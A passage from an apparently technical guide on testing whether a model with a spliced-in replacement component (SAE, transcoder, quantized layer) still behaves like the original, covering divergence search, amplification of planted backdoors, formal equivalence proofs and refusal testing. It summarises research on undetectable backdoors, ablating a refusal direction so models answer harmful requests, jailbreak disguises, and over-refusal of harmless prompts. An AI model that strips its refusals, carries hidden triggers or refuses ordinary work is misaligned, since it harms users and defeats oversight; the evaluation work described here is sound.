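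Converting a network to a phone format without quantization also produced disagreements, for 4% to 18% of images in TensorFlow Lite and 85% to 100% in Core ML. Xie and colleagues suspect that differences in floating-point precision are among the causes. When the original's top two answers are nearly tied, a changed answer is weak evidence of how close the replacement is. A tester should therefore maximize the divergence between the two networks' outputs, or count a changed answer only where the original's top answer leads by a stated margin.

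### Ranking, mutating and following gradients in text

The least demanding method for text is to run both models on a large pool of permitted inputs and rank the inputs by how much the models' outputs diverge, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did with their million pairs. The inputs it finds are all ordinary members of the pool, but it misses any that are outside the pool.

Mutation extends the search by editing the worst inputs in the ranking. A tester might take the worst 100, make 50 edited copies of each, discard those outside X, keep the worst 100 of what remains, and repeat. Ten rounds take 50,000 runs of each model. The edits can follow rules, such as swapping a name or a number, or a language model can write them, which helps keep the text fluent. Limiting how many descendants of one text survive each round helps prevent the final list from becoming 100 versions of the same sentence.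 Mutation works when small edits change the divergence gradually. If a failure depends on one rare word, the search will find it only if an edit happens to insert that word.

Gradients can show which part of the input to change, but they require access to the weights and suit images better than text. A program can brighten a pixel slightly, but each token enters the model as one fixed vector, so a small step along the gradient lands on a vector that matches no token. Researchers therefore use the gradient only to shortlist possible token swaps, then run the model to see which ones help. Wu and Hilton similarly used gradients to find inputs that trigger a rare token. The same idea works for finding inputs on which two models diverge, though the result may be unreadable unless the search also penalizes text to which the original model assigns low probability.

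Some replacements give poor gradients. Many SAEs keep only the k strongest directions and set the rest to zero, so the gradient gives no information about a direction just below the cutoff, even though a slightly different input might activate it. Rounding activations is worse, because the rounded value doesn't change when the input changes slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For these replacements, mutation may work better than gradient search even when the tester has full access.

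### Asking a language model where the two differ

The searches above return individual inputs, and a person then has to work out what they have in common. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, have a language model do that part:

1. Group prompts by subject and collect an answer to each prompt from both models.
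2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group and ask it to state how the two models differ.
3. Show a second language model this hypothesis and one answer to a new prompt, without revealing which model wrote it. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for which of the two models the answer resembles.
4. Keep the hypothesis if the scores separate the two models, with a correction that holds the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

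They tested the method by instructing one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona. In all four runs for each of 36 personas, at least one validated hypothesis described the persona, even though they left out the prompts about it. This standard is lenient because each run had up to 35 hypotheses, and on average 65% of them matched. A persona is also easy to notice because it affects answers on many subjects.

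Real changes were harder to detect than personas. Pope and colleagues report how often the second language model scores a random pair of answers in the right order, where guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.94 for personas. It was 0.74 for a Llama model retrained on another model's reasoning and tested on the same collection of prompts, and 108 of 135 hypotheses passed. It was 0.63 for a model with some facts edited, and 41 hypotheses passed.

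A validated hypothesis is a good source of new strata. If the hypothesis is that the spliced model leaves out units in cooking instructions, the tester can write 300 new recipes and measure how often it does so. The method will probably miss a failure that affects one prompt in 10,000, because the 20 pairs are unlikely to include it.

Model diffing compares two models to find how they differ, and some versions examine the models' internals. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once, with some directions reserved for each model alone. One comparison can produce thousands of candidate directions, but few of them matter. The researchers tested candidates by strengthening or suppressing them while the model ran. Suppressing one direction in Qwen3-8B led it to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The same direction appeared in all five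 repetitions, which shows that the method is consistent but not how many real differences it misses.

Examining the models' internals may not be worth the effort if the aim is only to find behavioural differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that an improved LLM-based method did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and typically found more abstract differences.

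### Amplifying a small difference

Rare behaviour becomes easier to find if one exaggerates whatever distinguishes the two models. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) does this with the logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. Written for a splice, the amplified logits are

ℓ_amp = ℓ′ + α(ℓ′ − ℓ),

where ℓ comes from the original, ℓ′ from the spliced model, and α sets the strength. A program samples a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats. In terms of probabilities, token i gets a weight proportional to q(i) · (q(i)/p(i))^α. Suppose the original gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the spliced model gives it 0.001. With α = 1 the token appears about 1% of the time, and with α = 2 about 9%.

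Goodfire tested amplification on models before and after fine-tuning. A small Llama model trained on medical advice, 5% of it bad, gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question in roughly 1 of 10,000 samples. Amplification raised the rate to 1 in 30. Another test used a model with a planted backdoor, which made it repeat a hateful phrase when the prompt contained a hidden trigger. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about 1 of 5,000 answers, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50, so a tester could learn what the backdoor does without knowing the trigger.

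The amplified frequencies overstate how often the behaviour occurs, as Goodfire points out, so the tester has to measure it in the ordinary spliced model. Too large an α also makes the text incoherent. That may be a bigger problem for SAEs than for fine-tuning, because a spliced SAE disturbs nearly every prediction and amplification magnifies all of that noise. The tester can also swap the two models in the formula to bring out behaviour that the splice has weakened. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* likewise amplifies differences between logits to expose what fine-tuning has hidden.

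### Inputs that reveal any change at all

A customer who uses a model through an API may want to know whether the provider has quietly replaced it, for instance with a quantized version. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely next token. Their method needs only the tokens the model returns.

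The method depends on a low sampling temperature, which is the number that divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities. If the logits of the top two tokens differ by g, the higher token's share of their combined probability at temperature T is 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). At T = 0.01, a tie gives 50%, and widening the gap to 0.05 raises the share to 99.3%, which a few samples can reveal. If the gap is already 2, the same change has no visible effect.

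To find border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues sent very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those with more than one answer. Rounding and small variations between runs make such prompts fairly common, and 78% of 131 commercial services had at least one. To check for a change, they sent five of these prompts three times each. On open models with known modifications, the test rated a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one 90% of the time, and 87% of the time when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. They also monitored 53 services for 23 days and flagged eight changes, one of which is confirmed in the provider's public log.

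Inputs near the decision boundary can reveal that a model has changed, but when a component has been replaced, that is already known. Very small disturbances can flip the model's output on these inputs, so a flip is very weak evidence that the replacement is bad. These inputs are useful after the test, for checking that the deployed model is still the one that was tested.

### States that no text produces

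Activations vary continuously, so one can avoid the trouble with tokens by using gradients to search for an activation h that makes the error ‖c(h) − r(h)‖ large. This search is fast and nearly always succeeds, but it will almost surely find an activation that no prompt can produce, perhaps one far from any that a prompt can. At the start of GPT-2, each activation is the sum of one of 50,257 token vectors and one of 1,024 position vectors, so the model can reach only about 51 million points in a 768-dimensional space. Later layers can reach many more, but the number is still finite for prompts of limited length.

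Mixing activations causes a similar problem. In the circuit tests of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, some connections carried signals from one sentence and the rest from another. There may be no single sentence that produces the combined state, so a high divergence in that state doesn't show that the full model ever enters it.

To check whether h is reachable, testers can collect, say, a million activations from real text at the same layer and measure the distance from h to the nearest one. They then take 1,000 fresh activations from real text and measure the distance from each to its nearest neighbour in that collection. If h is farther from its nearest neighbour than any of the 1,000 are from theirs, it is probably unreachable. If several layers contain replacements, the activations must come from the spliced model.

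Even if h is close to real activations, the two components may not differ on any permitted text. The next stage is to look for a permitted text whose activation is near h, splice in the replacement and measure the divergence on that text. Only a text that passes this check is a distinguishing input. If nobody finds one, h is still worth investigating, because the search may have missed such a text.

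### Making a failed search informative

A search that found nothing could have taken an afternoon or a month, so a report should give the permitted set, the methods, the number of starting texts, the number of runs of each model and the rule for stopping. It should also show how the highest divergence found changed as the number of runs grew. If it was 0.4 nats after 1,000 runs, 0.9 after 10,000 and 2.1 after 100,000, it was still rising when the search stopped. If it was 0.40, 0.43 and 0.43 at those same points, continuing the same search would probably add little, though a different method might find more.

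A search with a large budget may still be unable to find a failure, and no black-box search can rule one out. A positive control measures how good the search is. Someone introduces a known, harmless difference into one of the models, and the person running the search tries to find it without knowing what it is. The simplest method is to add a fixed vector to the replacement's output whenever a chosen word appears, scaled to produce a divergence just above the tolerance. Training a second replacement on data that leaves out one harmless subject, such as chess, gives a more natural difference.

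Ready-made sets of small changes also exist, such as TinyChange, which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) introduced. The version Chauvin and colleagues used included fine-tuning with 1 to 4,096 steps, random noise in the weights, and pruning that starts at about one weight in a million. These changes affect the whole model slightly, so they are useful for testing how small a general disturbance a search can detect. They are less suited to testing whether it can find a large failure on rare inputs, so planted words are useful too.

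Suppose a company wants to search for failures of a transcoder on customer-support chats. A colleague makes 30 altered copies of the transcoder, each with a different trigger word, ten at each of three levels of rarity. The search ranks 100,000 real chats and then mutates the worst. With invented results, the report might look like this:

| Chats containing the trigger | Chance that 100,000 chats include it | Planted differences found |
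|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10 of 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 8 of 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 1 of 10 |

The company then runs the same search on the real transcoder and finds nothing above the tolerance. Suppose a reader initially thought there was a 50% chance that the transcoder had a failure of the middle kind. The search misses 20% of those failures, so the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%. For the rarest kind, it falls only from 50% to 47%, so the search provides almost no evidence that the transcoder is free of such failures.

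Ten planted differences give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. At 95% confidence, finding 8 of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as 49%, which would raise the 17% to 34%, and finding all ten shows only that the rate is at least 74%. The calculation also assumes that real failures are about as hard to find as planted ones, which nobody can know in advance. It helps to plant several kinds of difference, and to use new ones after adjusting the search, because the tester may have tuned it to the old ones.

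A tester can easily add a negative control by running the same search on two copies of the original model with different batch sizes or numeric formats. This gives a floor for both the highest and the average divergence.

### When the worst input looks unnatural

Many people distrust optimized inputs because a string of fragments that nobody would type seems to be weak evidence about normal use. They are right when the claim is about average behaviour on support chats, where under-trained tokens also hardly matter.

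Ordinary inputs can also expose failures, and the worst ones for the IOI circuit were plain sentences. If a search restricted to fluent text or to one task finds a failure, the objection that the inputs are strange no longer applies. A tester can therefore search the narrowest set of inputs that the claim covers, then widen it and report how the highest divergence changes.

The divergence on a strange input may also have a cause that affects ordinary inputs. To find out, the tester can delete parts of the input to find which ones the divergence depends on, then put those parts into normal sentences. For example, if a carriage return before a number matters, the tester can try invoices pasted from Windows files. If the divergence never appears in normal text, that is worth reporting too, along with what the tester tried.

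Training can also produce unnatural inputs without anyone typing them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of an edited reward model, a model that scores another model's answers during training. Because training rewards high scores, the model being trained may drift towards answers the edit fails to handle, however odd. If the spliced model will serve as a reward model, the permitted set should include any text the other model could learn to write.

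## What can be proved for every input

After a failed search, a longer one might still succeed. A proof can rule that out. In equivalence verification, a program takes two networks f and f′ and a region X of inputs, and tries to prove one of two properties:

- ε-equivalence: ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ < ε for every x in X.
- Top-1 equivalence: f and f′ rank the same class first for every x in X.

Nothing is sampled, so the permitted share of exceptions δ is zero. The program may return a proof or a counterexample, or it may run out of time, which is no evidence either way.

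*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) shows that both properties are coNP-complete for networks with ReLU units, so, like exact equality, they are hard to check in the worst case. Practical tools therefore overestimate the range of output differences, computing one that is guaranteed to contain every possible difference. If that range lies within ε, the proof is complete.

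### One neuron by hand

*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) shows what goes wrong when a tool bounds each network separately. In its example, the original neuron computes ReLU(2.1x) and a rounded copy computes ReLU(2x), with x between −1 and 1.

The original's output lies in [0, 2.1] and the copy's in [0, 2], so the difference lies in [0 − 2, 2.1 − 0] = [−2, 2.1]. The upper end would require x = 1 in the original and x ≤ 0 in the copy. That can't happen because both receive the same x, but the separate intervals don't include this constraint.

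ReluDiff also keeps an interval for the difference itself. If a weight w in the original multiplies a value a, and w′ in the copy multiplies a′, then

w·a − w′·a′ = w′·(a − a′) + (w − w′)·a.

The first term is the difference inherited from earlier layers, and the second is the difference this weight adds. Here both networks start from the same x, so the inherited part is zero and the new part is 0.1 · [−1, 1]. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the interval stays at [−0.1, 0.1]. (ReluDiff's published algorithm has a looser limit on one side in this case, and a footnote gives the tighter one.)

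| Method | Difference before ReLU | Difference after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Bound each network alone | −4.1 to 4.1 | −2 to 2.1 |
| Track the difference | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| True range | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

Splitting the region at zero removes the remaining slack. Below zero both neurons output 0, and above zero the difference is exactly 0.1x. Tools split regions automatically until the bounds are tight enough, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. On one group of problems, ReluDiff needed about 66,000 pieces, while a tool that didn't track differences needed more than 66 million.

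Paulsen and colleagues also tried to prove that a network is equivalent to itself. ReluDiff proved this in under a second. One of the two older tools ran for several hours without finishing, and the other could not have succeeded however long it ran.

### The size of network that tools can handle

Paulsen and colleagues rounded the weights of 49 small networks from 32 to 16 bits and posed 842 problems, allowing each tool 30 minutes per problem. Their tool, ReluDiff, proved 745, and neither older tool proved more than 413. In one type of handwritten-digit problem, every pixel of a test image could change by up to 3 grey levels out of 255. ReluDiff proved all 100 of these problems for a network with two layers of 512 neurons, but only 22 of 100 for one with four layers of 1,024.

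Such a region holds up to 7⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10⁶⁶², far more than anyone could sample. But these images are all nearly identical, so 100 proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of 100 test images.

Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, replaces the intervals with zonotopes, shapes that preserve more of the relationship between inputs and outputs. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each, after pruning 5–30% of the neurons. With two minutes per problem on one processor core, VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 150 of 306 cases and found a counterexample in 153. A leading general-purpose verifier proved ε-equivalence in 121 cases and was typically 15 times slower on the problems that both solved.

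The largest networks in their tests had three layers of 1,024 neurons, or 3,072 in total, as many as in one of GPT-2 small's twelve MLP blocks. ACAS Xu was still among the benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

Tracking the difference helps most when the two networks have matching neurons and similar weights. VeryDiff's advantage shrank as the weight differences grew, and when the networks had four hidden layers instead of two. The method suits light pruning and rounding, but not transcoders. A transcoder's features have no counterparts among the neurons of the MLP block it replaces, so the weight difference would be about as large as the weights themselves.

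A proof about real numbers may not hold for the program that runs, especially where two outputs are nearly tied, because the program rounds its calculations. Teuber and colleagues point out that none of the available equivalence verifiers has a principled argument covering these rounding errors.

### Proving that the top answer stays the same

In Teuber and colleagues' experiments, a tight bound on the difference made the tool slightly worse at proving Top-1 equivalence. A small bound isn't enough to prove it if the original's top two classes are almost tied somewhere in the region, because even a tiny difference could swap them.

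They therefore require the same top class only where the original gives its own top class a probability of at least some threshold, which they call δ (not the share of exceptions in earlier sections). Writing p for it here, the top class's score must then exceed every other score by at least

ln( p / (1 − p) ).

At p = 0.9 this lead is 2.2. If no score changes by more than 1, the gap between any two scores changes by at most 2, so the top class can't change.

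This version can cover much larger regions. Teuber and colleagues tried it on 40 pruned networks that sort particle collisions, with 16 inputs and at most 160 hidden neurons, over regions of up to three standard deviations in every input. For a network with two layers of 20 neurons, pruned by 10% and retrained, VeryDiff took 300 seconds to prove that no answer given with at least 90% confidence changed. Across all 1,600 problems, it proved the property for 77 and found counterexamples showing it was false for 1,427.

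### Transformers

Results are much more limited for transformers, which *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) describes as largely out of reach of practical verification. The paper proves that deciding equivalence is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers whose attention heads each attend to only one position, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. It also cites a 2026 proof that verification is undecidable for ordinary softmax attention if numbers can have any finite precision. These worst-case results make a general-purpose tool unlikely, though a particular pair of models could still be easy to check.

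*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) narrows the problem by using a solver to check claims over 1,280 listed prompts. The claims concern a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks in a model of GPT-2's size. To make the checks possible, the researchers removed the model's normalization and replaced some attention heads with short programs. A tester could settle a claim about outputs by running all 1,280 prompts, so the solver is more useful for claims about the circuit itself, such as whether each connection is necessary.

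*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a transformer with a simpler machine that has finitely many states, then tests whether two such machines are identical. Its formal guarantees cover only a restricted architecture.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses large models, but it concerns a different claim, that two software frameworks implement the same model correctly. A verifier can approach that problem by rewriting one computation into the other step by step. No such rewriting can turn an MLP block into a transcoder, because the two are different functions.

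### How understanding shortens a proof

One can prove a claim about a very small transformer's behavior by running it on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined how much less computation a proof needs if one knows how the model works. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP block, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and the models got 99.92% right on average.

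The models all work in much the same way. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs that accuracy is at least some value:

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with up to three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
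| Also use the details of how attention works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the structure of a one-layer attention model. In the input 5, 12, 40, 9, for example, the largest number is 40 and the last is 9. Simpler inputs can be made by keeping the same maximum and last number and filling the remaining positions with copies of one number from the original input. If the model is right on every such input, it must also be right on the original. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the provable accuracy by less than five percentage points.

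The third proof avoids checking all these triples by treating attention as depending almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, which is nearly true. To allow for whatever this explanation leaves out, the proof sets the unexplained parts to the values that do the most harm, a method Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. The bound was tighter in models where the simplified attention was closer to the real one, even for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a model.

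Small unexplained errors can make the bound useless when they pass through several components. In these models, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying the whole product causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large to be useful. The problem grows with depth. If each layer could at most double an error, a proof would have to allow for a millionfold increase over 20 layers, though the actual errors might mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that this cancellation often has no short explanation.

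These proofs concern accuracy, so they limit disagreement only loosely. Two models that each meet the 95.3% accuracy bound could still disagree on up to 9.4% of inputs. A direct proof of agreement could give a tighter limit, since shared mistakes could count as matches. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for a language model with MLP blocks and normalization.

### Differences that outside tests cannot find

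Testers could hope to do without proofs by making the search good enough. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show that this can't work in general. They prove that someone can alter any classifier so that the following holds:

- Whoever has a secret key can slightly change any input and make the altered classifier give a different answer.
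- No efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

The result applies only when someone has deliberately altered the model, standard cryptographic assumptions hold, and the tester can query both models but not look inside them. "Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

However long a black-box search runs within that limit, finding no difference can't establish that the two components are equivalent on every input without some assumption about where the replacement came from. Positive controls don't solve this, because a planted trigger word is far easier to find than a difference protected by cryptography.

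The theorem shows that models with such a difference can be built. It doesn't suggest that an SAE or a pruned layer contains one when nobody has tampered with it, and nothing in ordinary training favors one. Quite simple tests found the failures on kisses and deep nesting. Claims that allow a share of exceptions also remain valid, since the inputs that trigger the backdoor must be vanishingly rare in the data. The statistical bounds still apply to ordinary traffic, but not to inputs from a user who has the key.

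Someone who tests a splice usually has the weights of both models, so the black-box result doesn't apply. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that, for two simple kinds of network, no efficient test can tell a tampered network from an honestly trained one, even with the full weights and training data. But the tester in that setting doesn't have the honest version of the same network for comparison.

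Where a replacement came from is therefore part of the evidence. A team that trains its own transcoder, from data and random numbers it controls, has little reason to worry about a hidden key. If an outsider supplies the transcoder, training a new one from the published recipe is safer than testing the supplied copy for longer. Training the supplied copy a little further may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that their black-box backdoors can survive it.

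### When to attempt a proof

A claim is easiest to prove when it covers only a short list of inputs, such as the 10,000 addition prompts. Running them all proves the claim for the hardware and numeric format used.

A single linear layer is another manageable case. Many language models rescale the vector entering each block so that its length is √d, where d is its number of dimensions. If quantization changes the layer's weights by ΔW, and s is the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch any vector, then the error in the layer's output has a length of at most s · √d. (Any fixed scaling after the normalization can be included in ΔW.) With d = 4,096 and s = 0.01, the bound is 0.64. Computing s takes little time, and apart from rounding in the computation itself, the bound holds for every prompt of any length. But it covers only the layer's own error, and extending it to the model's output brings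 back the problem of errors growing through the layers.

For small networks with a few numerical inputs, such as sensor readings with known limits, tools like VeryDiff are worth trying. The property to prove should be as narrow as the use allows, for instance that the top class stays the same where the original is at least 90% confident. If the proof covers only part of the input range, a program can use the original component for any input outside that part.

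If a verifier returns an activation as a counterexample, the tester must check whether some prompt can produce it, as with activations found by gradient search. Proofs about whole language models on open-ended text are not currently practical, including proofs that a model will still refuse every harmful request after a splice.

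## Building a test for refusal and other safety behaviours

Without a proof, evidence that a spliced model still refuses what the original refused has to come from running both models on prompts that could trigger a refusal.

### Why ordinary text misses refusal

Web pages rarely contain a harmful request addressed to an assistant, and even more rarely a refusal of one, so refusal hardly affects an average over web text. Some replacements were also trained on a model that had not been trained to refuse. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B using public SAEs trained on the base models. They checked that the SAEs transferred to the chat models, and anyone who splices in such an SAE should do the same.

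Refusal may also depend on a very small part of the activation. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), studied 13 open chat models. For each one, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, which gives a direction r (scaled here to length 1). They then removed that direction from every activation h:

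h′ = h − (h · r) r

Removing the refusal direction made the models answer many harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) also removed a random direction as a control. Phi-4-mini refused 95% of harmful requests with its refusal direction intact, 12% with that direction removed, and 94% with a random direction removed instead. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 87%, 2% and 89%.

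A replacement can lose such a direction and still have an excellent reconstruction score. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 1,000, and the refusal direction accounts for 5 of it, or 0.5%. An SAE that explains 99% of the variance leaves 10 unexplained, which could include all 5 along the refusal direction. Its output would then have the same value along r for every prompt, harmful or not, which is close to the effect the formula above is meant to produce.

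The share of variance along r also depends on the text. If the activation's value along r is 10 for harmful requests and 0 for everything else, and harmful requests make up a share p of the data, the variance along r is 100 · p(1 − p). That is 25 when half the prompts are harmful, but only about 0.01 when one in 10,000 is. Keeping the direction would barely reduce the training loss of an SAE trained on the second mixture.

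Some of the machinery behind refusal activates only on particular inputs. Yeo and colleagues found features that respond to harmful content, such as the word "bomb", and drive separate refusal features later in the network. Suppressing the harm features lowered the probability that the answer would open with "I", the usual start of a refusal, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Suppressing random features lowered it by 0.06 and 0.04, respectively.

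Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, also found evidence of redundant features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. A replacement that damages refusal in one layer might therefore pass a refusal test because a backup in a later layer takes over, but fail when a second replacement disables that backup. A refusal test should be run with all the replacements covered by the claim in place together.

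### More than one direction

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes later work that complicates the single-direction account. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for refusal directions. They found several that work independently, and whole cones of directions that all control refusal. Checking that a replacement preserves Arditi and colleagues' direction is therefore a reasonable diagnostic, but it can't substitute for testing the model's answers.

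Results for one kind of refusal may not hold for others. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that were beyond the model's abilities or too vague to answer. The cosine similarities between these directions were typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30–50% of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. If a test includes only harmful requests, the equivalence claim should be limited to those requests.

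Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful mainly at the request's last token, and whether to refuse it mainly at the end of the chat template. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. The spliced model may therefore fail to refuse even if a probe still detects harm in its activations.

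Leaving out the template tokens that follow the user's message had a large effect on the answers to plainly harmful requests:

| Model | Refusals with the closing tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

A small formatting mistake could thus change refusal more than the replacement does. Both models need the exact template that the product uses.

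The system prompt has to match as well. In *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), Llama 2 70B fully or partly refused 59.6% of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions with its original system prompt and 29.6% without it.

### Choosing the prompts

A refusal test needs five kinds of prompt:

- Plainly harmful requests, which the original nearly always refuses.
- Borderline requests, where its answer could go either way.
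- Disguised requests, such as a harmful question inside a story or followed by a string of characters optimized to prevent refusal.
- Conversations that reach a harmful request after several harmless turns.
- Harmless look-alikes, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?"

Public sets cover most of these. XSTest has ten types of look-alike, including figures of speech, violence in video games and private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues also made harmful versions of the questions through small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) collected jailbreak tactics from real chats and combined two to seven of them to disguise each prompt. A tester should disguise both harmless and harmful prompts, as they did, because otherwise a model that refuses every disguised prompt would get a perfect score.

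| Public set | What it covers |
|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 harmless look-alikes and 200 harmful contrasts, each a single English sentence |
| WildGuard's test set | About 1,700 prompts with answers, direct and disguised, harmful and harmless, in 13 risk categories, with human labels |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, with a classifier that judges whether an answer carries them out |
| JailbreakBench | Plainly worded harmful requests, often used to measure how well jailbreaks work |
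| SORRY-Bench | Requests to refuse, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice |
| OR-Bench and PHTest | Harmless prompts that models tend to refuse |

Newer sets are worth checking for, because developers may have trained the original on the older ones. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) takes jailbreak questions from S-Eval and harmless questions that resemble harmful ones from EvoRefuse and FalseReject. It then pairs questions that share the same wrapping and kind of risky content. *Minionese* adds a benchmark for other languages.

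XSTest and WildGuard's test set contain single prompts, so the tester may have to write the multi-turn conversations. As in the scripted test for long contexts, both models should receive identical earlier turns, including the assistant's replies. The tester can also send the final request by itself to see whether a lost refusal depends on the conversation.

If the product lets the model use tools, the tester should run the same harmful requests with tools as well as in chat. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) gradually removed a refusal direction and compared refusals in chat with refusals to act through a tool. In every model where both kinds of refusal measurably broke down, refusal through the tool failed after less of the direction had been removed. A splice could therefore pass in chat but fail when the model uses tools.

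### Prompts near the decision boundary

Suppose the model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is some internal score, and splicing in the replacement lowers s by 0.5 on every prompt:

| Original score s | Original refuses | Spliced model refuses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.9% | −0.4 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 81.8% | −6.3 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 37.8% | −12.2 points |

The same disturbance has about 30 times as much effect on prompts at the boundary as on firmly refused prompts. If a test set contains only requests that the original refuses 99% of the time, a splice could weaken refusal considerably and barely change the test result.

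To find boundary prompts, the tester can have the original model answer each candidate prompt ten times and keep the prompts it refuses two to eight times. The comparison then needs new answers from both models, because some prompts will have landed in that range by luck, and reusing the first ten answers would make the original look closer to the boundary than it is. One new answer per model isn't enough, because if the original refuses a prompt half the time, half of all pairs of its own answers will include exactly one refusal. With 20 new answers from each model to each prompt, the tester can compare refusal rates.

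Shortlisting candidates by their activations takes less work. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) uses the difference between the activations of harmful and harmless prompts to find harmless prompts near the boundary, which the model is most likely to refuse wrongly. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) defines the boundary through pairs of prompts on one topic that differ only in intent. Such pairs are easy to write. For example, a user could ask how a scam works so that a bank can warn its customers in one prompt, and how to run the scam in the other.

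Joad and colleagues sorted prompts by the original model's behaviour and built a test set with 50 each of harmful requests that it refused, harmful requests that it answered, harmless requests that it refused and harmless requests that it answered. Because the original refuses half of each kind, an intervention can raise or lower either refusal rate. The prompts that the original got wrong are much more common in this set than in real use, so the rates can't be used to estimate refusal rates in ordinary use.

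As with the border inputs used to detect silent model changes, a change in whether the model refuses is less serious for a boundary prompt than for a request that the original always refuses. The tester should therefore report results for these two groups separately.

### Judging the answers

Checking only the opening of an answer takes little compute. A test can measure the probability of a refusal phrase directly after the template, without generating text, and this also detects shifts too small to change any answer. But the opening may not match the rest of the answer, which can comply after an apparent refusal or decline part of a request after seeming to accept it. Röttger and colleagues saw Llama 2 call killing time at the airport unsafe and then suggest ways to do it. The model in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* often accepts the legitimate part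 of a request, declines the risky part and offers an alternative. It ended 20% of its safe answers to jailbreak prompts by saying it hoped the answer helped.

So the tester has to judge whole answers as well, and the choice of judge matters. Rao and colleagues compared judges on answers to XSTest prompts, using F1, a score out of 100 that drops when a judge misses refusals or reports false ones:

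| Judge | F1 for detecting refusals |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, counting every safe answer as a refusal | 64.1 |
| List of refusal phrases | 71.0 |
| WildGuard | 92.8 |
| GPT-4 | 98.1 |

Llama Guard 2 does badly here because it was built to detect harm rather than compliance. A response to "How to kill a Python process?" is harmless whether the model explains the command or refuses.

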